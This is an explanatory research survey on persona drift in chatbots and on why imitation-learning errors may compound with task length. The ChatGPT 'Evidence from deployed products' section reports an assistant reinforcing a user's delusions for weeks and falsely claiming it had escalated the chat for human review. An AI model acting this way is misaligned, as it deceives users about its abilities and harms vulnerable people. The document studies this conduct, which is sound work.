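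An anchoring text of about 78 tokens, inserted before the question, raised scores on the main test nearly to the maximum for almost all models. It consisted of two user messages with ready-made replies. One reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and the other showed it how to answer with a bare command. The reminder supplies the answer when the model is next asked for its favourite language, which makes the gain less impressive. The anchoring text also raised the scores of models that had hardly drifted. On four other output formats it improved compliance by 8.1 percentage points, but a placebo text with the same structure and no mention of persona did just as well. A short interruption, whatever its content, may be enough to stop a model from continuing in the style of the preceding text.

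Other conversations can change the default persona too. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* reports that Gemma 2 27B took on the personalities of simulated users, such as ironic or diplomatic ones, without being instructed to. The best-known evidence from real products comes from emotionally charged conversations, like the therapy-style ones in *The Assistant Axis*.

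### Evidence from deployed products

OpenAI's August 2025 statement about ChatGPT's safeguards in long interactions is significant because the company can see how its product behaves at scale, but it doesn't specify how long an interaction has to be before reliability falls, or how much it falls. The statement is also about safeguards, which can change independently of persona. A model could fail to direct someone to help without changing its character, or still refuse dangerous requests after its manner has changed completely.

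Much more is known about Allan Brooks, a ChatGPT user who spent nearly a month in a delusional episode in May 2025. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Steven Adler (2025) analysed his transcripts, which run to more than a million words. ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet. It also urged him to contact the US National Security Agency. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT claimed to have escalated the conversation for human review, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that it could not do that. Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages in the transcripts.

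The Brooks case shows that a widely used assistant can reinforce a user's delusions for weeks without anything in the product stopping it. It doesn't show how often this happens, and it's weak evidence about the cause. Brooks's messages changed along with ChatGPT's replies, so the length of the conversation is only one of several things that could have made the replies worse. The false promise to escalate may have had nothing to do with length, because a model can make false claims about its abilities in its first reply. Adler's suggested remedy, an up-to-date list of what the product can do, would help in short chats too. To test whether ChatGPT had drifted, someone would need to give the same model Brooks's later messages with and without the preceding weeks of conversation.

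### Why the measures disagree

Suppose a system prompt tells an assistant to teach by asking questions, but by turn 40 the assistant is giving students the answers. If a researcher asks about its teaching style, it may still describe itself as a tutor who asks questions, because the system prompt is still in its context. A researcher who relied only on a questionnaire would then miss the large drift visible in the lessons.

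Questionnaires seem to have this weakness. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, built a 300-item questionnaire around things that language models do, in case the usual ones failed because they were designed for people. The answers of the 25 models tested still did not predict their behaviour. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) reports that when simulated people went through life events, their questionnaire scores changed consistently, but their decisions in concrete situations barely changed to match.

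Questionnaire scores can also change when nothing relevant has happened. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) describes models that played patients and filled in a standard symptom questionnaire. Their answers were very consistent across separate conversations: 30% of the combinations of question and condition produced the same score in all 50 runs. Yet over nine exchanges of neutral conversation, scores rose in four of the five models tested this way. Higher scores mean more severe symptoms, so the assigned personas became more pronounced, as measured by the models' own answers.

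Self-reports still have some value. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026), models playing 75 known characters described their own personalities. These descriptions correlated at 0.62 with ratings from a community of human annotators, slightly better than profiles based on how the models acted in the role. So a model can often describe its assigned persona accurately. This is useful for checking that it has understood the role, but less useful for checking whether it is still playing it.

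Judges that read the replies come closer to measuring behaviour, but their ratings depend on what they are shown. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) describes a design in which models play students with ADHD and periodically fill in a questionnaire about themselves. Three other models rate only the latest three turns, without seeing the persona's instructions. If the student behaves calmly for those three turns, the ratings can differ from the questionnaire results even when both are accurate.

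Judges also use the same scale differently. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage users to become attached to them, had two judge models rate the same conversations. One scored 52.4% of turns as 0, while the other scored only 8.9% as 0. A finding that an assistant drifted in half of its replies could therefore mostly reflect the choice of judge. In the 57-session part of *ContextEcho*, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5, but five judges from different model families disagreed even about whether the gap was positive or negative. They agreed that Haiku and GPT-5.5 drifted more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, so comparisons between models are more trustworthy here than the size of any one model's drift. *ContextEcho* also counted features that need no judge, such as hedging phrases, stated preferences and reply length, and found the same broad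 change in the main session.

Embedding distance avoids judges altogether. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Luo and Laban ask a persona the same question before and during the conversation, and define drift at turn $t$ as

$$\text{Drift}^{(t)} = 1 - \cos\left(E(A^{(0)}),\, E(A^{(t)})\right),$$

where $A^{(0)}$ and $A^{(t)}$ are the two answers and $E$ is the embedding. If the answers point in the same direction, drift is zero. The trouble is that a good persona sometimes should change its answer. Their questions ask about the persona's concerns, emotions and motivations, and a client who arrives frightened about debt ought to sound different after receiving a workable plan. The formula counts that as drift, but the tutor who still describes its method correctly while giving away the answers would score close to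 zero.

Distance from the starting point also doesn't show whether a persona has faded into the default assistant, copied the user or become a caricature of itself. Luz de Araujo and colleagues could tell that their personas were fading because they compared each answer with both the intended persona and the same model without a persona.

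## Why can errors from copying an expert grow with the square of the length?

A longer task gives a learner more chances to make a first mistake and more steps for that mistake to affect. If the learner never recovers, both grow in proportion to the length, so the expected loss grows with the square of the length. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the loss can't grow faster than this. Their proof applies to any task made of steps, including a conversation, though they tested their remedies on a racing game and Mario Bros.

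### The proof

Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and each step has a cost between 0 (perfect) and 1 (the worst possible). $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost when policy $\pi$ acts for all $T$ steps. The expert $\pi^*$ always takes the same action in the same state, and an error is any action that differs from the expert's.

Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner errs at step $t$ in a state the expert has reached, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_T$. A developer can estimate $\varepsilon$ by testing the learner on recordings of the expert held out from training. However, $\varepsilon$ doesn't measure how often the learner errs in states the expert never visits.

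When the learner acts alone, it does exactly what the expert would have done until its first error, so it makes that error in a state the expert could have reached. The probability that the first error comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. It can be lower, because the learner must also have got through the earlier steps without an error.

After the first error, the learner may be somewhere the recordings never covered, so the proof assumes the worst: the learner pays the full cost of 1 at step $t$ and at every later step, while the expert would have paid nothing. That makes $T-t+1$ steps at full cost. Multiplying each probability by its cost and adding up gives

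$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon.$$

The second inequality replaces $T-t+1$ with $T$, which is at least as large. The last step holds because $T$ numbers with average $\varepsilon$ add up to $T\varepsilon$. If errors are equally likely at every step, the first sum is $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$, about half the final bound.

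Syed and Schapire's *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* reaches the same bound with an argument that is easier to remember. At most a fraction $T\varepsilon$ of runs contain any error, and the total cost of a run is at most $T$, so the excess cost is at most $T\varepsilon \times T$.

An expert who always acts the same way is a poor model of people writing text, because a question usually has many good answers. But *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the bound still holds if $\varepsilon$ measures the distance between the learner's and the expert's probabilities for each action instead of the rate of wrong actions.

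### An example that reaches the bound

The proof makes a very pessimistic assumption about what happens after an error, but some tasks satisfy it. Sokolov's lecture slides, *Behavioral Cloning* (2018), describe one with three states, which in driving terms could be a junction, a road and a ditch. The expert turns onto the road at the junction and stays on it without penalty. The learner does the same with probability $1-T\varepsilon$, but otherwise drives into the ditch. The expert would know how to get out, but the learner doesn't, so it receives a penalty of 1 at every step until the end.

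On the expert's states, the learner errs with probability $T\varepsilon$ (which must be at most 1) at the junction and never on the road, so its average error rate over $T$ steps is $\varepsilon$. Its expected cost is $T\varepsilon \times T = T^2\varepsilon$, which equals the bound. With 50 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the learner matches 99% of the expert's recorded actions, yet half of its runs end in the ditch and the expected cost is 25.

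The bound is tight here because one error takes the learner permanently out of familiar states. The ditch is escapable, so a learner that had seen how the expert gets out would lose little. Training methods such as DAgger are meant to supply those examples by letting the expert correct the learner in states the learner has reached on its own.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) uses an older example by Kääriäinen that is closer to text. A learner predicts a sequence of labels, each 0 or 1, and sees the correct previous label during training. If the labels in a sequence are all the same, repeating the previous one works very well. Suppose the learner does this but accidentally flips the label 1% of the time. In training it is wrong on 1% of labels. When it has to use its own previous label instead, one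 flip makes every later label wrong until another flip undoes it. The assistant that kept using its guess of 60 square metres for the fence failed in much the same way. Reusing a figure from earlier in the text usually works, but it repeats the error if the figure was wrong.

### What a 1% error rate costs

How much a 1% error rate costs depends almost entirely on recovery. Suppose a learner on track goes off track with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and a learner off track gets back with probability $r$. Every step off track costs 1. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes a two-state model of this kind for language models that can recover from errors. The probability of being off track at step $t$ is

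$$f_t = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+r}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon-r)^t\right],$$

and adding up $f_1, \dots, f_T$ gives the expected excess cost. If the learner never recovers, $r=0$ and the formula becomes $f_t = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, the probability of at least one error so far. Kääriäinen's example has $r=\varepsilon$, because the same accident that causes an error also undoes it. The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

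| Steps | Each error costs one step | 10% chance of recovery per step | 1% chance of recovery per step | No recovery | Upper bound $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 8.4 | 29 | 37 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 90 | 476 | 901 | 10,000 |

At 1,000 steps, learners with the same score on the expert's recordings differ by a factor of 90. Even a modest ability to recover helps greatly over a long task, because a learner with a 10% chance of recovering at each step stays off track for only about ten steps on average.

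The growth is quadratic only while $T$ is well below $1/\varepsilon$, which is 100 steps here. For small $\varepsilon t$, $(1-\varepsilon)^t$ is close to $1-\varepsilon t$, so $f_t$ is close to $\varepsilon t$ and the total is close to $\varepsilon T^2/2$. Without recovery, going from 10 to 20 steps multiplies the total by 3.7, close to the factor of 4 expected from quadratic growth, and going from 100 to 200 multiplies it by 3.1. From 1,000 to 2,000 steps, the factor is only 2.1, because nearly every run has already gone off track and each extra step adds about 1 to the total. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore write the limit as the smaller of $T$ and $T^2\varepsilon$, up to a constant.

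This limit falls at the same point in a conversation whether we count in tokens or replies. If one token in 10,000 is a fatal error, a 300-token reply has about a 3% chance of containing one, so errors stop growing quadratically after roughly 10,000 tokens, or 34 replies.

### What this predicts for each turn

The total number of failures in a conversation is awkward to measure, but the failure rate at each turn is easy to plot. If the total grows with the square of the length, the rate must rise roughly linearly from turn to turn. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and no recovery, 1% of conversations are off track at turn 1, 10% at turn 10, 39% at turn 50 and 63% at turn 100. The curve then flattens, reaching 95% at turn 300.

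If the learner can recover, the failure rate levels off earlier and at a lower level. With a 10% chance of recovery per turn, it reaches 8% by turn 20 and levels off at about 9%. So a plateau can still occur when errors lead to more errors. A plateau near 100% fits a learner that never recovers, while a low plateau implies that the learner recovers often or that errors never compounded much.

These are averages over many conversations. In the model without recovery, each conversation goes from entirely right to entirely wrong in one step, and the average rises smoothly only because that step comes at different times in different conversations. A gradual rise in the average is therefore not evidence that individual conversations get worse gradually.

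Researchers also have to decide whether an inherited mistake counts as a new one. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave a model a list of words with a number for each. At every turn the user named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. If the model adds wrongly at turn 3 and correctly after that, its total is still wrong at every later turn, although it has made only one mistake. The researchers therefore measure turn accuracy, the share of runs where the latest addition is right even if the previous total was wrong. They separately measure task accuracy, the share of runs with no mistake so far.

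Under the theorem, the inherited total can count as a cost at every turn. But only a fall in turn accuracy is relevant to whether one error makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues found such a fall in open models that answered without reasoning first. The largest Qwen3 model they tested did best, but its task accuracy still dropped below 50% within 15 turns, despite a nearly perfect first turn. A fall in turn accuracy fits the theorem, but it could also come from the growing length of the context.

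In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) tried to measure the growth directly for ordinary text. They had GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, continue Wikipedia passages up to a length of 512 tokens, and used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on such passages as a stand-in for the expert. The loss at each step was the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the next token. The researchers describe the growth in total loss as near-quadratic.

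The effect is smaller than that description suggests. When GPT-2 always chose the most probable token, total loss was about 60 to 70% higher than it would have been without accumulation. In the worst case, like that of the driver who stays in the ditch, it would have been hundreds of times higher, since $T^2\varepsilon$ is $T$ times $T\varepsilon$.

### The argument that long outputs must fail

People often confuse the quadratic result with a simpler argument, whose best-known advocate is the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If each token has a probability $e$ of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

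$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

Under the formula, a 1% error rate per token would leave only 13% of 200-token answers correct. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that LeCun still used the formula in slides for a September 2025 seminar, with the condition "assuming independence of errors". He had already called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

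In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) state the conditions under which the formula holds. There has to be a single correct answer, the output has to match it token for token, and the error rate has to be about the same at every position when all the preceding text is correct. Copying out a long password might meet these conditions, but explaining photosynthesis doesn't, because an explanation can be worded in many ways and can still work despite a badly chosen word.

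For the study of drift, the formula's biggest problem is that it treats every slip as total failure. Suppose two assistants each have a 1% chance per turn of making a first error, but one recovers at the next turn and the other never does. Over 100 turns, both have a 37% chance of a flawless conversation, but the first gets about one turn wrong on average and the second gets 37 wrong. The share of flawless conversations can't show whether errors compound. The medical test that stopped at the first wrong switch has the same weakness.

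A model can also notice a mistake and correct it, or a program can check each step and make the model try again. If a checker caught 90% of the errors in the 200-token example and the model retried those steps, the chance of a correct answer would rise from 13% to about 82%. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that this kind of checking could recover a good plan from a model that predicts each token well but sometimes makes mistakes. They are more worried about tasks where training never produces an accurate next-token predictor, because no amount of checking can recover a plan the model hasn't learned.

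The assumption of a constant, independent error rate is also doubtful. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that errors happen mostly at a few key tokens, where the model makes a real decision. At a fixed length, uneven risk makes little difference. A 1,000-token answer has an 82% chance of being correct whether 20 tokens each carry a 1% risk of error and the rest carry none, or all 1,000 carry a 0.02% risk. But if an answer twice as long contains only a few more key decisions, its chance of being correct falls much more slowly than the formula predicts.

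Some tests have found the opposite. *LongProc* (2025), a benchmark in which models write out long procedures, used accuracy at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens to predict accuracy on longer outputs, assuming a constant error rate. Actual accuracy was generally lower than predicted. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), the share of perfect outputs on repetitive tasks stayed close to 100% for short sequences, then dropped to zero faster than any constant error rate would allow. The paper concludes that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones.

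That may be true, but earlier *errors* can't explain the drop. The chance of a perfect output is the product of the chances of getting each step right when all the previous steps were right. After one mistake the output has already failed, so further mistakes don't change the score. A faster drop means that long sequences are harder even for a model that has made no mistakes yet, which could be due to length or lost attention.

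Sinha and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, its chance of a flawless run falls to one half after $\ln 0.5/\ln p$ steps, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement that looks small on a short test can therefore make a model useful for much longer tasks, even if it can never recover from an error, as LeCun assumes.

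### What an upper bound can explain

The theorem gives an upper bound on the total loss, and the actual loss may be much lower. An assistant that never drifted would satisfy the bound, and so would one whose total loss grew in proportion to the length. Once $T$ exceeds $1/\varepsilon$, the bound is higher than $T$, the largest total loss possible in any run, so it no longer rules anything out.

Papers sometimes treat the bound as a description of what usually happens. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) uses it to explain why small agents trained on a large model's work struggle with long tasks, and derives an upper bound proportional to the length for its own training method. A smaller upper bound is a good reason to try the method, but it doesn't prove that the actual loss is lower, because the loss from behaviour cloning may already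 have been far below its own bound.

Behaviour cloning would not produce the learner in the tight example. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that it would solve that example perfectly after a single demonstration, which shows the right action in every state the expert visits. They then construct harder tasks where the quadratic growth is unavoidable. For any learner given $N$ demonstrations, there is a task with $|\mathcal{S}|$ possible states where its expected loss is at least of the order of $|\mathcal{S}|T^2/N$.

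So quadratic growth can occur even with a well-chosen learner. But in those harder tasks, a state missing from the demonstrations has nothing useful in common with the others, so the learner can only guess. A language model rarely sees the same long context twice, but it copes by using what it learned from similar ones. Explaining drift with the quadratic result requires evidence that this ability fails when the context contains the model's own mistakes, and that the model then seldom recovers. The bound also uses only the rate of wrong actions, whereas next-token training minimises log loss, which can give stronger guarantees.

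## Does the quadratic result hold for models trained by next-token prediction?

The quadratic result does not hold in general for these models. If a model can reproduce the expert exactly and has enough complete demonstrations to learn from, its total loss grows at most in proportion to the length of the task, so a longer task need not make the average step worse. Foster and colleagues proved this for log loss, which developers use to train language models. Total loss can grow faster when the model cannot reproduce the expert. Some assumptions also fail for real assistants, in ways that no current theorem covers.

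### Next-token training fits whole sequences

Log loss is the quantity that behaviour cloning minimises: $-\log p$ for each recorded token, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so adding up these losses gives minus the log-probability of the whole sequence. A conversation also contains the user's messages, but their probabilities don't depend on the model's parameters. For a recording with states $s_h$ and actions $a_h$ over $H$ steps,

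$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} -\log \pi(a_h \mid s_h) = -\log P^{\pi}(\text{recording}) + \text{a term that does not depend on } \pi,$$

where $P^\pi$ is the distribution of complete runs when policy $\pi$ acts. Next-token training therefore selects the model that makes the complete recordings most probable, even though it works on one token at a time.

This lets Foster and colleagues measure how far a model is from the expert over complete runs, using squared Hellinger distance. For every possible run $o$, take the square roots of the two probabilities, square the difference between them and add up the results:

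$$D_H^2(P, Q) = \sum_o \left(\sqrt{P(o)} - \sqrt{Q(o)}\right)^2.$$

The squared distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if they have no run in common. If the expert always writes the same reply and the model writes it 99% of the time, the squared distance is 0.01, which is also the model's chance of writing something else.

Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the model could represent, and suppose the expert is one of them. With $n$ complete demonstrations, the policy $\hat\pi$ that minimises log loss satisfies

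$$D_H^2(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^*}) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The logarithm of $|\Pi|$ measures how much there is to learn. The length of the task appears nowhere in the formula, although it can still matter if longer tasks need a larger $\Pi$.

### Why judging whole runs removes a factor of the length

Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let $J$ be the expected total reward and $R$ the range of total reward in a run. If one score between 0 and 1 covers the whole conversation, $R = 1$. If each of the $H$ steps gets such a score, $R = H$. Foster and colleagues prove that

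$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 4R \cdot D_H^2(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^*}).$$

Since the squared distance is at most of order $\log|\Pi|/n$, the total loss grows linearly with length when every step gets a score, and doesn't grow when the whole conversation gets a single score. The bound holds for any reward in the given range, so the score could measure accuracy, instruction-following or consistency of persona.

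The proof uses the probability $\rho$ that the model and the expert disagree at least once in a run. As in Syed and Schapire's argument, only those runs can lose reward, so the expected loss is at most $R\rho$. $\rho$ is the same whether the model or the expert is acting, because the two produce identical runs until they first disagree. Recordings of the expert are therefore enough to estimate how often the model will leave the expert's path, despite covariate shift. The last step bounds $\rho$ by four times the squared Hellinger distance.

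The proofs of the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound instead add up the error rates of all the steps to get an upper limit on the chance of any error in a run. That sum is close to the true chance only when the errors fall in different runs. An error rate of 1% over 100 steps could mean about one error in almost every run, or 100 errors in 1% of the runs. The sum is 100% in both cases, although 99% of runs in the second case have no errors.

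Demonstrations limit $\rho$ directly. Suppose a candidate policy departs from the expert in a fraction $p$ of runs. The chance that none of $n$ demonstrations reveals a departure is $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. With $|\Pi|$ candidates, the chance that at least one policy this bad goes undetected is at most $|\Pi|e^{-pn}$. This bound equals $\delta$ when $p = \log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 5\%$, $p$ is 0.17%, whether each demonstration has 10 steps or 1,000.

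Quadratic growth returns if the learner needs a separate rule for every step, because $\log|\Pi|$ is then proportional to $H$. This is why the theorem doesn't contradict Rajaraman and colleagues, whose hardest tasks allow a different rule at each step. Most language models are transformers, which use the same parameters at every position, so they are closer to the favourable case.

Under the theorem, the share of runs off track can rise from turn to turn, but it can't exceed $\rho$ at any step. If $\log|\Pi|/n$ is 0.001 and we ignore $\delta$, $\rho$ is at most 0.8%, which is far below the losses in tests of real assistants.

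Nobody can put realistic numbers into the formula, though. A network with ten billion parameters of 16 bits each has a $\log|\Pi|$ of about 110 billion, so the bound would rule nothing out until there were nearly 900 billion complete demonstrations. The effective number of policies is probably much smaller, but it's unclear by how much. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting how loss changes with length than for predicting how large the loss is.

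### Loss stayed flat in two games but rose in the text task

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on four tasks. For each length, they recorded an expert network and trained a new network with the same architecture on the recordings, so the learner could represent the expert. They also rescaled the rewards so that the expert's total stayed about the same at every length. On that scale, linear growth in total loss appears as a flat line and quadratic growth as a rising one.

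Neither Walker2d, where a simulated figure has to walk, nor Beamrider, an Atari shooting game, becomes harder to learn when it lasts longer. In Walker2d, loss was about the same for runs of 50 and 500 steps. In Beamrider, loss fell slightly as runs got longer, perhaps because a longer recording contains more examples.

The Walker2d result is better than the proof alone would suggest. Walker2d's actions are continuous joint movements, which a learner never copies exactly, so an argument based on the first disagreement doesn't apply directly. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) suggests that some dependence on length may be unavoidable in continuous control, because cloning guarantees a match only near the expert's path. This problem doesn't arise with text, since a token is either the same or different.

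Loss clearly rose only in the text task, where a small GPT-2-style network received the start of a string of brackets and had to complete it with exactly $H$ symbols, closing every bracket in the right order. With a fixed number of demonstrations, performance got worse as $H$ increased. The researchers explain that longer strings require a more complex expert, so $\log|\Pi|$ grows too. As a rough measure of complexity, they multiplied the sizes of the expert's weight matrices, and the logarithm of the product rose with $H$. In a simple driving game, both this measure and the loss rose only slightly.

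That explanation is plausible, but the product of weight sizes is a crude measure, and the explanation is needed for the only task that resembles language generation. The experiments also don't show that log loss made the difference, because training on squared error worked about as well in Walker2d and the driving game.

### An expert who could have answered differently

Counting disagreements doesn't work for an expert whose answers vary, because two samples from the same expert would disagree too. Foster and colleagues therefore compare the distributions of runs, and find that when each step gets a score, total loss is at most of order $H\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$. Halving this bound takes four times as many demonstrations, whereas halving the earlier bound took only twice as many. They prove that for some tasks no method can do better, even one that can question the expert during training.

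To see where the square root comes from, suppose an expert chooses a good approach in the first reply 60% of the time, and every later step depends on that choice. A learner with $n$ demonstrations can estimate that 60% only to within about $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the learner chooses the good approach slightly less often than the expert, it loses reward at all $H$ steps in the affected runs.

Most choices of wording matter much less than this. If no single choice changes the expert's expected total reward by more than a constant, the bound falls to order $\sqrt{H\log|\Pi|/n}$ plus a term of order $H\log|\Pi|/n$. Whether a conversation meets this condition depends on its content. Rephrasing a greeting changes little in the rest of the conversation, but whether the assistant asks for the height of a fence can affect every later answer.

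### Two meanings of "quadratic"

With a varying expert, the number of demonstrations needed to keep total loss below a fixed level can grow with $H^2$. Ross and Bagnell's result instead allows total loss to grow with $H^2$ when the learner's error rate is fixed. The table compares these two results with the bound for a deterministic expert. It omits constant factors and assumes that $\log|\Pi|/n = 0.001$, that every step gets a score, and that each model is used at the length it was trained for.

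| Bound on total loss | Total, 10 steps | Total, 100 steps | Per step, 10 steps | Per step, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $H^2\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ (older analysis) | 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| $H\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ (deterministic expert) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| $H\sqrt{\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n}$ (varying expert) | 0.32 | 3.2 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

Only the older bound allows average performance per step to get worse as the task gets longer. The bound for a varying expert is higher than the older one at 10 steps, but its average per step doesn't change with length.

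The two kinds of quadratic are easy to confuse because they can require the same amount of data. To keep total loss below 1, the first and last bounds in the table both require about $H^2\log|\Pi|$ demonstrations, so a 100-step task needs 100 times as many as a 10-step task. However, a total loss of 1 is a much stricter target over 100 steps than over 10. If the target is a fixed average loss per step, a long task with a varying expert needs no more demonstrations than a short one.

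Drift happens after training is finished, so the amount of data is fixed. The need for more demonstrations is therefore not evidence that an assistant's errors accelerate during a conversation.

### What happens when no available model matches the expert

The results so far assume realisability, which means that some setting of the parameters reproduces the expert exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies misspecification, where no setting does. If the best available model has a squared Hellinger distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the expert, next-token prediction can select a model whose squared distance is of order $\varepsilon^2 H$, up to a constant limit. More data doesn't fix this, because the worse model scores better on the training objective.

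An invented example shows how. Suppose the expert always writes the same 1,000-token reply to a given question, and training can produce only two models:

- The patchy model copies the expert perfectly, except in one conversation in 1,000, where the user writes in a rare language. There it gives each correct token a probability of only 37%, which costs about 1 in log loss.
- The sloppy model gives each correct token a probability of 99.91% in every conversation, which costs 0.0009.

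Over a whole reply, the patchy model's average loss is $0.001 \times 1{,}000 \times 1 = 1$, and the sloppy model's is 0.9. Training therefore selects the sloppy model, even though it makes at least one mistake in 59% of its replies, compared with 0.1% for the patchy model.

With 10-token replies, training would still select the sloppy model, but it would make a mistake in only 0.9% of them. The patchy model's rate would stay at 0.1%. Choosing the wrong model therefore multiplies the mistake rate by 9 for these short replies and by about 590 for longer ones.

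This restores the quadratic bound. The inequality with $4R$ holds for any model that copies a deterministic expert, however badly. If every step gets a score, then $R = H$, so a squared distance of $\varepsilon^2 H$ gives a bound of $4\varepsilon^2 H^2$ on the total loss.

Foster and colleagues can avoid the length factor under misspecification, but only by defining a good available model more strictly. They use the chi-squared divergence, which becomes enormous if a model gives very little probability to something the expert writes. The patchy model is a very poor match by that standard, so the guarantee doesn't help in the example.

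### Can a better training objective avoid this?

Changing the loss for each token can't remove the problem completely. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for any objective that adds up losses token by token, there is a task where the squared distance is at least of order $H$ times the best available. However, the proof covers models with separate parameters for each step, whereas a transformer shares its parameters across steps. The best available squared distance in their example is also only $2^{-H}$, so for 100 steps, even 100 times that distance is negligible. They acknowledge this second limit and describe finding a stronger example as an open problem. Their result for ordinary log loss doesn't depend on such tiny distances.

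In principle, the factor can be avoided altogether. Rohatgi and colleagues adapt a statistical method called the $\rho$-estimator, which compares candidate models on complete sequences. For each candidate, it finds the rival that beats it by the most, then selects the candidate whose strongest rival has the smallest advantage. No sequence can contribute more than a fixed amount to the comparison, so a few disastrous conversations in a rare language wouldn't rule out the patchy model. The selected model is within a constant factor of the best available model at any length. But the method has to search over pairs of models, which is impractical for large networks.

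A faster method with the same guarantee probably doesn't exist. The researchers prove that, if a standard problem in cryptography is hard, no efficient algorithm can keep the factor constant, or even close to constant, for a simple class of models that choose each token from fixed features. They leave open whether an efficient method could achieve an intermediate factor, such as $\sqrt{H}$. For a vocabulary of two tokens, they reduce the factor to $H/K$ by learning $K$ tokens at a time, but the computation required rises very steeply with $K$.

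Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, argue that the factor of $H$ results from measuring error with Hellinger distance. They instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence over complete sequences, which is the expected extra log loss compared with the expert's own probabilities, and is exactly what next-token training minimises. By this measure, next-token training gets within a constant factor of the best available model at any length, and the dependence on $H$ moves to the part of the error that more data can reduce.

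That is correct, but it doesn't help the user in the example, because the sloppy model has the lower KL divergence (0.9 against 1) and still makes mistakes in most of its replies. Xu and colleagues also note that the divergence of the best available model typically grows with length, so a constant multiple of it grows too.

A model can still be useful when its KL divergence grows. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) describes a task where the divergence was large, but next-token training still gave good responses enough probability, at a range of lengths, that generating several responses and picking the best one worked. An assistant in an ordinary chat usually gets only one attempt, and that attempt stays in the context.

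A guarantee can also depend on the length through a constant. In *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) prove guarantees for a student that can't fully copy its teacher. $H$ doesn't appear in them, but a limit on how far the student's probabilities can stray from the teacher's over a whole sequence does, and the researchers warn that this limit may grow with $H$. In the bracket task, $\log|\Pi|$ may also grow with $H$.

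### Misspecification can hurt without a long task

A mismatch between model and expert can also cause failures unrelated to length. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) treat a complete response as a single action, so $H = 1$ and errors can't compound. They prove that learning from demonstrations can still fail, because the expert may rarely produce the responses that a limited student could learn.

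Their experiments compare experts that the student can and can't represent. In the first case, they trained an expert with reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the expert's answers. The student could represent this expert because both had the same architecture, and it matched the expert's accuracy on number puzzles and maths problems. In the second case, a student with three billion parameters learned school maths from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far stronger model that solves more than 95% of the problems, and fell well short of that accuracy.

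This result supports the theory for realisable experts in real language models. The comparison with DeepSeek is less clear, because an expert trained from the student's own starting point probably also writes in a style more familiar to the student. The researchers also didn't vary the length of the task, so the gap could be the same for short and long answers.

### Demonstrations that contain mistakes

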